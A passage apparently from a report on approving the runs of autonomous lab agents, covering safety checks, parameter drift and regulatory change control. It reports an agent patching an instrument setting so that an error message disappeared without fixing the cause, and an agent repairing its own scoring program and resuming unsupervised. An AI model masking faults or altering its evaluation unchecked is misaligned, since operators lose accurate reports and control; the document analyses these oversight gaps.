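The method will, with high probability, never make an unsafe run if the first setting is safe and the chemist knows how fast the hazard can change. The second condition is hard to meet for a reaction that can decompose. The pressure may barely change over a wide temperature range and then jump when gas starts to form, and the chemist cannot tell from the cooler runs how steep that jump will be.

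The hazard must also be measurable in ordinary runs, and in the heat example it isn't. As long as the cooling works, a run at 80 °C and 1.5 moles per litre might peak at 85 °C, and SafeOpt would classify it as safe. The temperature would reach 212 °C only if the cooling failed. Even a long series of successful runs would therefore provide no data on the worst case, so the chemist still needs the calculation.

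Synthron's previous plant manager had used a cruder method of the same kind. He started new products at batch sizes based on experience and increased them until a sight glass showed the condenser was close to flooding or another warning appeared, such as rising pressure. This may have found workable sizes for standard recipes, but it didn't show his successors how far a new combination would be from the limit.

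Chen and colleagues suggest in their 2026 survey that an agent can use failures to learn where experiments stop being feasible, which saves runs later. That makes sense when a mixture sets into a gel or clogs a tube, because the laboratory can tolerate a few such failures. For a runaway reaction, the first failure may be the accident the rule was supposed to prevent. They also describe controlling how often an agent breaks a constraint, and a laboratory could reasonably accept a 5% rate for clogs but not for fires.

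### Checking the state of the reactor

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a safety architecture for autonomous laboratories in which known limits apply to the whole state of the equipment. The state includes temperatures, pressures, positions and stocks, as well as the settings the agent requested. Each rule is a function of that state, and the state is safe only if it satisfies every rule at once:

S = {x : h₁(x) ≥ 0, h₂(x) ≥ 0, …, hₘ(x) ≥ 0}.

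The heat rule can be written in this form as h(x) = 160 − T − 88 · c. Four separate ranges can also be written this way, so the notation doesn't exclude unsafe combinations unless someone writes the joint function.

Before a run, software simulates the whole path from the current state to the requested one and tests it against the rules. The path matters in one of the paper's cases, where the agent asks to add all the catalyst at once and the simulation predicts that the temperature would spike by, or to, 300 °C. The system refuses, and the agent switches to adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passes. Both plans could use the same materials, so limits on quantities might not have distinguished them. The paper presents this as a documented intervention but doesn't name the reaction, the laboratory or the date, so the case is more useful as an illustration than as evidence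 that the system works.

While a run is under way, Safe-SDL uses a control barrier function. This kind of rule lets the safety margin h shrink only slowly, and more slowly the smaller it gets:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ · h,

where γ is a positive constant. If a command would break the rule, the controller replaces it with the closest command that wouldn't.

The heat example shows how this could work if the chemist adds the starting material gradually to reagent already in the reactor. Let c now mean the starting material that has not yet reacted. When some of it reacts without cooling, T rises by exactly as much as 88 · c falls, so the margin stays the same. Cooling increases the margin, and adding more material reduces it. Ignoring dilution, the rule allows an addition rate of at most

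(cooling rate + γ · h) / 88.

With cooling of 2 degrees per minute and γ = 0.1 per minute, the limit is 0.11 moles per litre per minute at a margin of 80 degrees and 0.034 at a margin of 10 degrees. At zero margin it is 0.023, the rate at which the cooling can just remove the heat. If the cooling fails, its term drops to zero and the pump slows towards a stop as the margin disappears.

This protection depends on the controls having enough influence on the dangerous quantities, which *Safe-SDL* assumes. If the method adds all the starting material at once, slowing the pump afterwards has no effect, so the approved method would have to require slow addition. The controller also needs data on how much material is still unreacted, which a thermometer alone can't provide. If the controller changes a command, the record should show what the pump actually did, or the optimizer will attribute the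 yield to settings that were never used.

For new reactions, *Safe-SDL* recommends cautious assumptions about heat until someone has measured it, so a person must again decide what to assume. Software might help with that decision. Liu and colleagues suggest extending their Toronto system with El Agente Seguro, a chemical safety agent that Kang, Leong and colleagues presented in June 2026. A laboratory considering the agent could start with an easy test by giving it the heat data and the two ranges from the example. If it checks each range separately and reports no problem, it has missed the unsafe combination, as a hurried reviewer might. A useful assessment would identify the 212 °C corner and propose a rule that excludes it.

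## How a run can leave what the reviewers foresaw

The corner that reaches 212 °C is already in the chemist's widened search space, so a careful calculation can find it before anyone approves the campaign. Other problems appear only after approval. The optimizer may move to conditions nobody thought about, a technician may open a new bottle, or the software may treat a failed measurement as a result. All three are forms of parameter drift, in which a campaign's settings or surrounding conditions move away from those the reviewers considered while the campaign still counts as approved.

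There are four kinds of drift, and they need different remedies.

| What changes | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The settings move to a permitted region nobody examined | The optimizer goes from cool, dilute mixtures to hot, concentrated ones | Finding the worst permitted run before approving the limits |
| Something outside the listed settings changes | A new bottle of reagent, a shifted lamp or a larger reactor | Recording stocks and equipment, and repeating a known run to detect changes |
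| Somebody amends the limits | 20 runs become 30 | Approving the amendment as carefully as the original limits |
| The objective or a recorded result changes its meaning | A failed reading counts as a very bad one | Approving the rule that turns readings into results, and keeping the raw readings |

### The contact-angle campaign

All four occurred within 2 hours and 38 minutes in Möller and colleagues' contact-angle campaign. Their agent, Óptima, had to find a mixture of water, ethanol and the surfactant SDS with a contact angle of 65° ± 1°. An automated platform called RAISE prepared each mixture and measured the angle from an image of a drop, at about one measurement a minute. The initial limits allowed up to 60% ethanol and up to 1% SDS. The operator had asked for small, explicitly approved increments, so the agent ran a few mixtures at a time and then waited for permission to continue.

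| Runs | Ethanol allowed | What happened | Best angle so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mixtures based on the literature, then 2 from Bayesian optimization | 0–60% | All four gave readings | 70.3° |
| 10 more | 0–60% | RAISE rejected one request, for 60% ethanol | 70.3° |
| 2 after the first revision | 0–50% | The optimizer moved to higher ethanol levels | 68.6° |
| 5 more | 0–50% | Two measurements failed | 68.6° |
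| 5 after the second revision | 0–50% | All five gave readings | 68.1° |
| 1 that the agent chose directly | 0–50% | The mixture with 50% ethanol gave the best reading | 67.8° |

The first problem arose in the second of the ten runs, when the optimizer called for 60% ethanol with 1% SDS. RAISE mixes two stock solutions and could guarantee a mixture only if each ingredient was at no more than half its stock concentration. The ethanol stock was pure, so the limit for ethanol was 50%. The operator's original instructions had left out this constraint.

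The campaign's script recorded every failure as a contact angle of 180°, the theoretical maximum for a drop that doesn't wet the surface at all. This false reading missed the target by 115 degrees, while the two mixtures from the literature had missed it by 6.4 and 7.7. Many optimization programs rescale results by their spread before fitting a model. With one reading of 180° among five near 71°, the spread is more than 40 degrees, so a real difference of 2 degrees between two mixtures almost disappears.

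The optimizer could not detect that the reading was false, so all eight of its remaining suggestions in that increment stayed below 20% ethanol, and none improved on 70.3°. The better mixtures, found later, contained between 32% and 50% ethanol.

After these runs, the operator told the agent about the constraint and approved a first revision. The revision lowered the ethanol limit to 50%, dropped the false reading and carried the 13 real ones into a new campaign. Within two runs, the optimizer had reached 68.6° at 32% ethanol. But the revision kept the rule for failures, so when two of the next five measurements failed, the script recorded 180° for each. Both were at 30 to 36% ethanol, close to the best mixture so far.

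This time the mixtures were feasible. The experimentalist traced the failures to a slight shift in the backlight's position relative to the drop, which disrupted the software that finds the drop's outline. Nobody told the agent about the shift during the campaign.

Óptima found the faulty rule when it analysed the results. It proposed a second revision that included all 18 real readings and a new rule, and the operator approved it. Under the new rule, the script would retry a failed measurement up to twice, then leave it out of the data if it still failed. The next five runs all succeeded, so the rule was never needed.

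Even after the false readings stopped, the agent still attributed them to the mixture rather than to a shifted lamp. For the last run, it chose the highest permitted ethanol level but avoided high levels of SDS, where the two measurements had failed.

The angles are weak evidence of how much the revisions helped. During the session, RAISE measured one mixture three times and got 73.6°, 73.4° and 71.4°, a spread of 2.2 degrees. The best reading improved by 3.6 degrees over the whole session, and by only half a degree in the five runs after the second revision. The optimizer's choices are better evidence of the harm from the false reading, because it suggested eight mixtures in a row below 20% ethanol and then moved to 32% once that reading was gone. But the first revision also changed the ethanol limit, so the effect of removing the reading is hard to separate from the effect of the new limit.

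### What approving each run would have caught

Per-experiment approval would have had a good chance of stopping the request for 60% ethanol. A reviewer who knew the platform could have seen that the two stocks together would exceed the total volume. If the SDS stock was 2%, for example, ethanol would have taken 60% of the volume and SDS another 50%. The same person might miss this when approving a range of 0 to 60%, because a range doesn't prompt anyone to add up the volumes. However, a refusal would have helped only if the script didn't record it as another failure with an angle of 180°.

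The eight suggestions below 20% ethanol are harder to catch. Each was feasible and harmless, so a reviewer who saw only the proposed settings would have had no reason to refuse it. A reviewer who also saw the results would have noticed a reading of 180° among readings near 71°. Ethanol makes water spread more easily, so a chemist would not have believed that the mixture with the most ethanol gave 180°, the largest possible angle.

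For the two failed measurements, RAISE returned the message "contact angle measurement failed, retry experiment", which the script converted to 180°. A reviewer who read the message would probably have repeated the measurement, but one who saw only the number in the data might not have.

Reviewers could not have discovered the shifted backlight from a proposed run, because each request contained only the amounts of ethanol and SDS. Someone had to examine the equipment, which a reviewer can skip when approving the next mixture from a screen. Even after the experimentalist found the cause, the campaign continued without that information, so the laboratory also needed a way to add such findings to the record.

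The time needed for reviews is a weak argument against per-experiment approval in this case. At one minute each, 27 reviews would have added less than half an hour to a session of more than two and a half hours. If the operator had approved three runs at a time instead of ten, only one of the eight misdirected suggestions would have run before the next pause. But a pause helps only if the operator looks for the right problem. After the ten runs, the operator approved a correction to the ethanol limit but not to the rule for failures, which then caused the same trouble again.

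The easiest time to fix the problem was before the first run, because the script contained the 180° rule from the beginning. One review of how the campaign would handle failures could have prevented all three false readings, but only if the reviewer had recognised the problem. Giving a failure a bad score can seem like a sensible way to keep an optimizer away from it.

### Changes that the approved settings don't show

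The backlight is one example of a condition that affects a run without appearing among its settings. Another is the measurement protocol in the flow-chemistry campaign on RoboChem-Flex, which measured yields from fluorine signals using nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a technique that detects signals from particular kinds of atom. Before the first run, the operator asked Óptima for a preview of its request to show a colleague in the laboratory. The preview listed the reaction conditions and a measurement time of 1.64 seconds but not the protocol, so the platform would use its default.

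The first run failed because the instrument didn't accept 1.64 seconds. The agent changed the time to 1.6 seconds, which was on the instrument's list of accepted values. The operator then noticed that the request was for a hydrogen measurement, asked for the fluorine protocol, and had the agent restore the original time. The operator explained that the mismatch between the two settings had caused the error. No further run had started by then.

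The agent had earlier said the default protocol was worth confirming after the first result, so it had not missed the issue entirely. But its first repair would have removed the error message without fixing the cause. The campaign could then have continued with every reaction setting inside its approved range while the instrument was set to detect the wrong element. The approved method should have included the protocol and the measurement time, and any change to either should have required the operator's agreement.

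Scale can also change without changing the listed settings, because chemists often describe reactions in concentrations and ratios. A mixture with 0.4 moles per litre and 1.3 equivalents has the same description in a 10-millilitre reactor and a 100-millilitre one. The larger reactor releases ten times as much heat, but if it is the same shape, it has only 4.6 times the surface to lose that heat through.

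At Texas Tech University, nobody had written down the limit on scale. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* says that two professors who led research on explosive compounds had told some students about a limit of 100 milligrams and assumed that senior students would pass it on. None of the students the investigators interviewed said they knew of a strict limit, and they thought of "very small amounts" as 200 to 300 milligrams. The Board's *CSB Releases Investigation into 2010 Texas Tech Laboratory Accident* (2011) says instead that few of them believed a strict limit existed, and adds that the laboratory had no formal system for checking compliance.

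Two of the students were making a derivative of nickel hydrazine perchlorate in batches of 50 to 300 milligrams. They needed more for their tests, which included dropping a hammer from various heights onto samples of 15 to 20 milligrams. They also worried that small batches might differ, so they decided to make about 10 grams at once, roughly 100 times the limit. They didn't consult the professors, and no written rule required them to.

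The students had found that small amounts didn't explode on impact when wet, and they assumed the larger batch would behave the same way. On 7 January 2010, the senior student was breaking up clumps in about half of the material when it detonated. He lost three fingers and suffered burns and an eye injury.

The students had a good scientific reason to make a single batch, since it would remove a source of variation from their results. An optimizer working with noisy measurements might favour larger batches for the same reason if its limits didn't fix the quantity.

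Students in these laboratories also didn't need permission for "small" increases in quantity or changes in temperature, and they decided for themselves what was small. Such a rule doesn't limit the total change. Someone who increases a batch by 20% each time can go from 100 milligrams to more than 10 grams in 26 steps. The students at Texas Tech made most of the increase in one step, but a rule about step size would fail in either case if nobody had defined "small".

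The research groups had already had a warning when another student confused the units and made 30 grams of an explosive compound. One of the professors learned of this at a group meeting and immediately divided the material into smaller amounts, but nobody reported the incident outside the groups. After the explosion, a safety board for the wider research programme recommended a maximum of 500 milligrams. The professors at Texas Tech chose a limit of 50 milligrams and had a university committee document it.

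No optimizer was involved, and the laboratory lacked other basic protections, including written procedures and a formal hazard evaluation. The case is therefore poor evidence about how often an agent would exceed a limit, but much better evidence that an informal limit can fail even when the people who set it believe it is in force. For an agent, the equivalent of a spoken limit is one that the operator mentions in conversation but nobody adds to the software check.

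### Amending the limits

A written limit can change after approval. In the Toronto measurement campaign, the researcher raised the limit from 20 injections to 30 about 20 minutes after approving it. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went into the campaign record without another approval card.

The researcher was entitled to make this change, and ten extra injections could do little harm. How the change was made is more worrying than the number of injections. The software checked each request against the limits in the record, so if someone changed the record, it would enforce the new limits as reliably as the old ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this allowed changes to approved limits outside the approval process.

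The campaign used 20 injections, so it would have stayed within the original limit anyway. The instruction to measure every well had a larger effect. The agent could still choose the order and the repeats, but it could no longer skip wells. A log entry that recorded only "20 to 30" would omit this more important amendment, which changed the task itself. An amendment may also change no numbers, as when the RoboChem-Flex operator dropped one of two objectives.

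A campaign can also exceed its approved number of runs without an amendment if some runs don't count. In the contact-angle campaign, the reported total of 27 evaluations leaves out five measurements on the real platform: four tests of the campaign's code and one preliminary check. These were harmless, like the Toronto injections made before approval, but such runs would matter with a scarce or toxic reagent.

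Widening the search space usually requires more review than adding runs. Möller and colleagues describe an explicit example of such widening in a computational search for laser materials. Óptima assembled each candidate molecule from end caps, bridges and a core, and the published catalogues of 42 caps, 68 bridges and 162 cores allowed 462,672 combinations. The agent started with only 360 of these, built from small fragments, and widened the search to 2,592 after 16 successful calculations.

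The agent chose new candidates by a fixed rule. It took the fragments from the molecules that offered the best compromises among its three objectives, then added other fragments similar in size, composition, structure and physical properties. Möller and colleagues say that the operator kept strategic control over such expansions and over the number of calculations.

A person could approve this rule in advance, but could not list the 2,232 new candidates until the first results came in. That is acceptable on a computer, where a poor candidate wastes some processing time. If a laboratory were to make the molecules, a review of the original 360 would not cover the new ones, because similarity in size and composition is an unreliable guide to toxicity. Someone would have to check the added fragments before the first synthesis.

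During the expanded search, the agent also repaired the program that evaluated the molecules, tested the repair, and resumed without human help. Such a repair can still change what a score means, making results from before and after it incomparable. Rescoring a few of the earlier molecules would be an easy way to check.

A smaller search space can also include candidates that the old one lacked. In another computational campaign, Óptima searched for porous crystals called metal-organic frameworks, which it assembled from building blocks. Its first search space had 2,800 combinations, of which only 420 could be built. The agent proposed replacing it with a list of valid combinations, and the operator agreed. The new list had only 109 entries, but the agent had expanded the set of connecting pieces from 10 to 19, so roughly half of the entries lay outside the old space. A reviewer who compared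 only the totals would have seen just a reduction, so software should compare the entries themselves and show which are new.

### Whether drift inside the limits is only a badly drawn limit

A sceptic can object that a campaign cannot drift while it stays inside its approved limits, because the person who approved those limits accepted every run within them, including the strange ones. On this view, if one of those runs turns out badly, the limits were wrong from the start, and the laboratory should redraw them instead of faulting the optimizer's choice of run.

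This is largely right about settings that nobody examined. A dangerous combination of settings within the approved ranges is dangerous before the optimizer reaches it, and the 60% ethanol limit was wrong before anyone requested 60%. Asking the approver to confirm each move to unexamined settings would treat a mistake in the limits as a change in the campaign.

The objection is also a reason not to interrupt a campaign too often. The move to 32% ethanol took the contact-angle campaign well beyond its earlier readings and gave the best result up to that point. If every unfamiliar setting required a new approval, campaign-level approval would gradually turn back into per-experiment approval.

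The objection has less force when the change is in something the limits don't mention. The search for the worst run treated the hazard h as depending only on the settings x. Let z stand for everything else that affects a run, such as the age of the stocks, the condition of the equipment and the position of the lamp. What a careful approver establishes is then only that

h(x, z₀) ≤ the most the laboratory can accept, for every x in the search space S,

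where z₀ describes the laboratory at the time of approval. If z later changes, the same settings can become unsafe. Redrawing the boundary of S may not help, because a setting that was safe on Monday and is unsafe on Thursday is at the same point in the space on both days. The same applies to results, since an identical mixture can give a reading before the lamp shifts and none afterwards.

The sceptic can answer that the limits should have included z as well, and for many conditions this is right. The reactor volume, the NMR protocol, the age of a reagent and the rule for failed readings are all known sources of trouble, so limits that omit them are faulty.

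But this works only for conditions that somebody thinks of in advance. Few approvers would specify the position of a backlight, and a list long enough to include it would also include hundreds of details that rarely matter. Approvers could instead set limits that are safe under any plausible change in z, but those limits could rule out most of the useful search space. They also wouldn't prevent misleading results, because a harmless mixture can still give a false reading.

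The laboratory needs a way to detect changes in conditions that nobody has listed. It can periodically repeat a reference run with known settings. If a mixture that gave a reading an hour ago now gives none, the equipment is a more likely cause than the chemistry. If RAISE had repeated one of its earlier mixtures after the first failed measurement, the operator might have checked the lamp sooner. A single repeat could still miss a fault that affects only some measurements.

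A reference run can also show a gradual change, but only one larger than the normal variation. The three readings of the same mixture on RAISE have a standard deviation of about 1.2 degrees. If the laboratory reacted only to readings more than three standard deviations from the average, it would ignore any shift smaller than about 3.7 degrees, which is more than the entire improvement in that session. Three readings are also too few to estimate the variation well, so the laboratory would need more repeats to set a useful threshold.

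Repeating a reference run after every ten ordinary runs would increase the number of runs by about 10%, and it would still miss faults that appear only under heavier demands. The fouled condenser at Synthron, for example, might have passed a test with a small batch, which would not have needed its full cooling capacity. A reference test for a safety system has to demand as much of the equipment as the worst run the limits allow, preferably with a harmless liquid.

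## When regulated fields require a new approval

Chemical plants, drug makers, animal laboratories and medical device manufacturers already have rules on which changes to approved work need a new approval. Most let people make changes freely within certain limits but require approval to go beyond them. Only a few of these rules apply to a laboratory that lets an agent choose its runs.

### Hazardous chemicals in US laboratories

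The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has had a standard for laboratories, 29 CFR 1910.1450, since 1990. *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* covers only "laboratory scale" work, in which one person can easily and safely handle the containers. The employer must write a chemical hygiene plan setting out the procedures, equipment and work practices that protect employees. The plan must name the circumstances in which an operation needs prior approval from the employer or the employer's designee, according to FindLaw's copy of the full text, current to January 2025.

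The standard leaves those circumstances to the employer. Lab Manager, a trade publication, gives work with a potentially explosive chemical as an example. An employer could also require approval for each run, for each campaign, or for anything involving a particular solvent. Under this clause, work that the plan doesn't name can start without prior approval. The evidence for the list can be fairly general. The plan must be capable of protecting employees from health hazards and keeping their exposure below legal limits, and the employer must review it at least once a year.

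If a laboratory makes a by-product of unknown composition, the employer must assume that it is hazardous and apply the chemical hygiene plan to it. An optimizer that moves to hotter, more concentrated mixtures may well produce unidentified by-products, so this duty can arise mid-campaign even if nobody amends the limits.

The standard is weaker on heat and pressure. It defines a hazardous chemical by its effects on health, such as toxicity or skin corrosion, or by its ability to suffocate. This definition excludes explosive and flammable chemicals, which the standard defines as physical hazards. An employer could therefore follow the wording on health hazards closely and still have no approval rule for a reaction that might burst its reactor.

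### Management of change in chemical plants

OSHA's process safety rule, section 1910.119, covers larger quantities. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR, the government's online edition, current to 13 August 2026) applies to sites with 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more of certain flammable liquids in one location. Other highly hazardous chemicals have their own thresholds.

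The employer must first compile what it knows about the process. The file must cover how the chemicals react, how stable they are when heated, and what happens if the wrong materials mix. It must also include the largest intended inventory, the safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and the consequences of going outside them. A team then analyses the hazards. At least one member must have experience of that process, and another must know the method of analysis. A team must update the analysis at least every five years.

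After that, the employer needs a written procedure for changes to the chemicals, technology, equipment or operating procedures. Before any such change, the procedure must address five matters:

- its technical basis
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes to the operating procedures
- how long it will last
- who must authorize it

The employer chooses who authorizes the change, and the rule doesn't require a regulator to agree. It also doesn't explicitly allow operators to change settings within the safe limits without authorization. But moving to a setting that the limits and the operating procedures already cover changes nothing on the list, so it seems fair to treat it as needing no new authorization.

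The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A plant can swap a worn pump for another of the same specification without a review. But the exemption also covers changes that could affect results if the specification doesn't rule them out. If a laboratory specifies a reagent only as "98% pure", a new bottle qualifies even if the other 2% used to be water and is now an acid that speeds up the reaction. A lamp of the right model would also qualify if it were mounted a few millimetres to one side, as long as the specification didn't mention its position.

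A written procedure would have required the managers at Synthron to address how their changed recipe would affect safety, but a procedure doesn't guarantee a good review. Their chemist might still have estimated only the change in boiling point.

### Design space in drug manufacture

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and industry agree on common guidelines, came closest to approving a search space. Its guideline Q8, *Pharmaceutical Development*, defines a design space as the combination and interaction of material properties and process settings that a company has demonstrated to assure product quality. The company proposes the space and a regulator approves it. Working inside the space does not count as a change, but moving outside it does and would normally start a regulatory process. The European Medicines Agency's page, *ICH Q8 (R2) Pharmaceutical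 development*, still carries the second revision, from 2009.

Companies earn this freedom with experiments, prior knowledge and risk assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Q8, Q9, and Q10 Questions and Answers* (2026) explains that they don't have to study every interaction but must justify the ones they choose. They also don't have to make full-scale validation batches at the outer limits of the space, provided they explored it sufficiently during development.

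A company that studies one parameter at a time gets a proven acceptable range, which is more limited. Within this range, the parameter gives acceptable material as long as all the others stay constant. ICH states that a combination of such ranges is not a design space, and the numbers in one of its examples help explain why. In that example, two parameters of granulation, the step that turns powder into larger grains, affect how well the finished tablets dissolve, and the aim is more than 80% dissolution.

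| Parameter held constant | Acceptable range of the other parameter |
|---|---|
| Parameter 1 at 46 | Parameter 2 from 0 to 1.5 |
| Parameter 2 at 0.8 | Parameter 1 from 43 to 54 |

Someone who combined the two ranges would approve a rectangle from 43 to 54 and from 0 to 1.5. But single-parameter experiments would have covered only two lines through that rectangle, crossing at 46 and 0.8, and would provide no data on the corner at 54 and 1.5.

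Suppose dissolution is 88% where the lines cross, a figure ICH doesn't give, and raising either parameter alone to the top of its range (54 for parameter 1, 1.5 for parameter 2) lowers it to 80%. If the two 8-percentage-point drops add up, raising both parameters lowers dissolution to 72%, and the tablets fail. This can happen without any interaction between the parameters, because each range uses up the whole margin by itself. An interaction could make the result better or worse.

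ICH offers two ways to define the space properly. The company can use the equation for 80% dissolution as a curved boundary, which is a joint constraint, or it can choose a smaller rectangle, from 44 to 53 and from 0 to 1.1, which permits less but is simpler to operate. The rectangle made from the two separate ranges is two-thirds larger than the smaller rectangle. Some of the extra area may be acceptable, since the curved region is also larger than the smaller rectangle, but the separate ranges don't show which part.

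Regulators accept proven ranges on narrower terms. EMA's *Questions and answers* (2017) specifies that a company may deliberately move one parameter through its range while the others stay at their targets or within normal variation. With two parameters, the permitted settings form a cross. A software check that only compares each setting with its own range would allow the full rectangle, including corners that nobody approved. To enforce the actual permission, the check would also have to refuse any run that deliberately moves more than one parameter away from its target.

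That restriction would severely limit an optimizer. If each of the chemist's four parameters has ten settings, including its target, the agent could try only 37 of the 10,000 combinations, those that move at most one parameter off its target. A chemist who wants the agent to search the rest has to study how the parameters act together before approving the campaign.

Changing an approved design space takes more work than moving within it. EMA treats a wider range or an added parameter as a Type II variation, its category for substantial changes. If the regulator has approved a protocol for the change in advance, a simpler notification is enough. Narrowing the space also typically needs a Type II variation, because a company would usually narrow it only after discovering that part of it gives poor material.

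A laboratory can reasonably be less strict and let an agent tighten its own bounds without a new approval, but it should find out why the agent tightened them. If the agent excluded a region because the reactor overheated there, the original limits were wrong, and the approver needs to know before the next campaign.

### Analytical procedures

*ICH Q14 Guideline on analytical procedure development* (EMA, 2023) describes a counterpart for assays, the method operable design region. This is a set of combined ranges for two or more parameters within which a measurement procedure is fit for its purpose. The company proposes the region based on development and validation data, and the regulator approves it. The company can then move within the region without notifying the regulator, but must notify it when leaving or expanding the region.

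A company that can move within the region without new approval still has to run checks. It must have validation data for the part of the region it uses routinely, and before moving to another part, it must assess whether it needs more. A typical procedure also includes a system suitability test, usually on a material with known properties, and the results are valid only if the system passes. This test serves the same purpose as a reference run in an optimization campaign.

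Companies may not be making full use of this freedom. *The Role of Enhanced Analytical Procedure Development in Facilitating Post-Approval Changes* concludes that the potential of Q14 and a related guideline, Q12, remains unrealized, and suggests that companies are probably unsure how to use their development data to persuade regulators. Studying a region in advance is worth the money only if the approver accepts the evidence.

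### Changes to animal experiments

US institutions that experiment on animals need approval from an Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee. The National Institutes of Health's *Guidance on Significant Changes to Animal Activities* (2014) covers proposed changes to approved projects. Significant changes generally need review by the full committee or a designated member, though UCLA notes that a committee has some discretion over what counts as significant.

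Since 2014, some significant changes have also had a quicker route. The committee approves a written policy for a class of changes, and a veterinarian it has authorized then verifies each change. NIH (2023) allows this in its own laboratories for changes in anaesthesia or experimental substances, in the method of euthanasia, and in the duration, frequency, type or number of procedures. Forsyth's policy (2023) covers injections, including changes to the site and dose.

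The veterinarian acts as an expert who confirms that following the approved policy is appropriate for the animals and the circumstances, according to Boston University's *Veterinary Verification and Consultation (VVC) (IACUC)*. This check doesn't repeat the committee's review. The committee must review the policies themselves at least every three years, according to Upstate Medical University's *Veterinary Verification and Consultation (VVC)*.

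A chemistry laboratory could copy this arrangement for solvent changes. A safety committee would approve a list of solvents and the conditions for using each, and a chemist on duty would confirm that a proposed swap fits the list and suits the reaction. This would keep researchers from deciding alone whether a change is permitted, as the students at Texas Tech did with "small" increases.

### Planned changes to AI-enabled medical devices

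A manufacturer that wants to retrain the software in an AI medical device after it is on the market can include a predetermined change control plan in its original marketing application. The FDA then authorizes the modifications in advance. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes the previous version, which also provided for advance authorization.

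A predetermined change control plan has three parts: a description of the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). An update covered by the plan needs no new application, but some other modifications still do (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

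For example, a company might plan to retrain software that finds fractures in X-ray images. Its plan could specify the test images and the minimum accuracy a retrained version must reach before it goes to hospitals. If the FDA approved the plan, it would be approving a version that didn't exist yet, on the condition that the company tests it as agreed.

This resembles approving an optimizer's selection rule before anyone knows which runs it will select. One difference is that the company can test new software on stored images before any patient depends on it. A chemist can calculate the heat of a proposed run or try a smaller amount first, but cannot fully test a reaction without running it.

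### The objection from unexplored regions

These regimes are poor precedents for campaign-level approval if they all require people to study a region before moving freely in it. An optimization campaign enters a region because nobody knows what happens there. In drug manufacture, such a campaign would be part of the development work that comes before a design space. Citing Q8 to justify the campaign would assume that the design space already exists, when it is only a possible result of the campaign.

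The objection is correct about yield. An approver cannot claim that every run in the chemist's search space will give a good product, which is roughly what a design space assures. But the approver doesn't need that assurance, because the only harm from a run with a 3% yield is wasted material and time. The approver needs an upper limit on the hazard, and can often find one without knowing the yield.

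The heat calculation for the chemist's reaction assumes that all the starting material reacts, so its worst case is the same whether the actual yield is 3% or 95%. The maximum amount of gas can be calculated in a similar way. If each molecule of starting material can release at most one molecule of gas, a run with 10 millimoles can produce no more than about a quarter of a litre at room temperature. OSHA's process safety rule also requires safe limits on temperature, pressure and composition, and yield is not among the information it lists for setting them.

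A region can therefore be well studied for hazard even if its yields are unexplored. This answers the objection for hazards that depend on what goes into the reactor, such as the total volume or the amount of a toxic reagent. It is less convincing for hazards that depend on how the mixture reacts. Gas produced within a volume limit may still be poisonous. If a different reaction takes over at 80 °C, a measurement made at 25 °C may greatly underestimate the heat released, so the chemist has to measure how the mixture behaves up to the highest temperature it could reach. If the agent is allowed to add unlisted reagents, there may be no hazard data for calculating any limit.

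Limiting hazards also doesn't make the results reliable. In the Liverpool campaign, the strongest mixtures saturated the hydrogen detector, and an optimizer that maximizes the reading will tend to move towards those conditions. Q14's approach helps because a company can establish the range in which a measurement is reliable without knowing which sample will score highest. The Liverpool researchers could have tested the detector with known amounts of hydrogen before the campaign and rejected any reading above the detector's reliable range.

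### Which rules bind a laboratory that uses an agent

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Laboratory standard | US employees may be exposed to hazardous chemicals in laboratory-scale work |
| Process safety rule | The process involves at least the threshold quantity of a covered chemical |
| Design space (Q8) | A company seeks or holds approval to market a medicine and chooses to define a design space |
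| Analytical procedures (Q14) | The assay tests commercial medicines for release or stability |
| Animal protocols | The assay uses live animals at an institution that the federal animal rules cover |
| Predetermined change control plans | A manufacturer wants to update AI software in a medical device under a plan |

Some of these texts are only recommendations, even within their own fields. The FDA's questions and answers on Q8 are nonbinding, and so is the agency's guidance on change control plans, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. A company may take another approach that complies with the underlying law. For most research campaigns, the drug and device rules are analogies, as are the animal rules for an assay on cells or purified proteins.

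The chemist's 60 runs contain 600 millilitres of reaction mixture in total, so they are very unlikely to trigger the process safety rule unless they are part of a much larger process. The laboratory standard applies if any of the chemicals meets its definition of hazardous, and the employer is responsible for complying whether a person or an agent chooses the settings. The standard exempts uses with no potential for exposure, such as test strips and pregnancy-test kits. A sealed, automated reactor probably doesn't qualify, because someone still has to fill and clean it.

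The standard also excludes work that simulates a production process. A campaign to find settings for a factory might fall under this exclusion, in which case other OSHA health standards would apply.

The employer may designate someone else to give prior approval. The standard doesn't define "designee", but it requires the Chemical Hygiene Officer, who advises on the plan, to be an employee. An employer that named the agent as the designee would be relying on a doubtful reading, and the agent would be approving its own proposals.

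A chemical hygiene plan that requires approval for "new reactions" may not make clear whether run 40 is new if it uses the same ingredients as run 1 at a much higher temperature and concentration. The employer can settle this by stating in the plan whether the agent needs approval for each run or for the campaign, and which changes to the campaign limits require the designee's agreement.

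## Approving in stages and asking again on stated triggers

A hygiene plan can require approval several times in a campaign without requiring it for every run. The chemist could approve a batch of runs each morning, open the search space in stages, review only the more hazardous runs, or approve the whole campaign on condition that certain events pause it. A laboratory can also combine these designs, as the operator of the RoboChem-Flex campaign did.

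### Approval by batch

Under batch approval, the reviewer still sees the exact settings of every run, but reviews several runs at once. Twelve one-hour runs fit between one morning and the next, so the chemist's 60 runs would need five morning reviews. The reviewer can also spot accidental duplicates within a batch.

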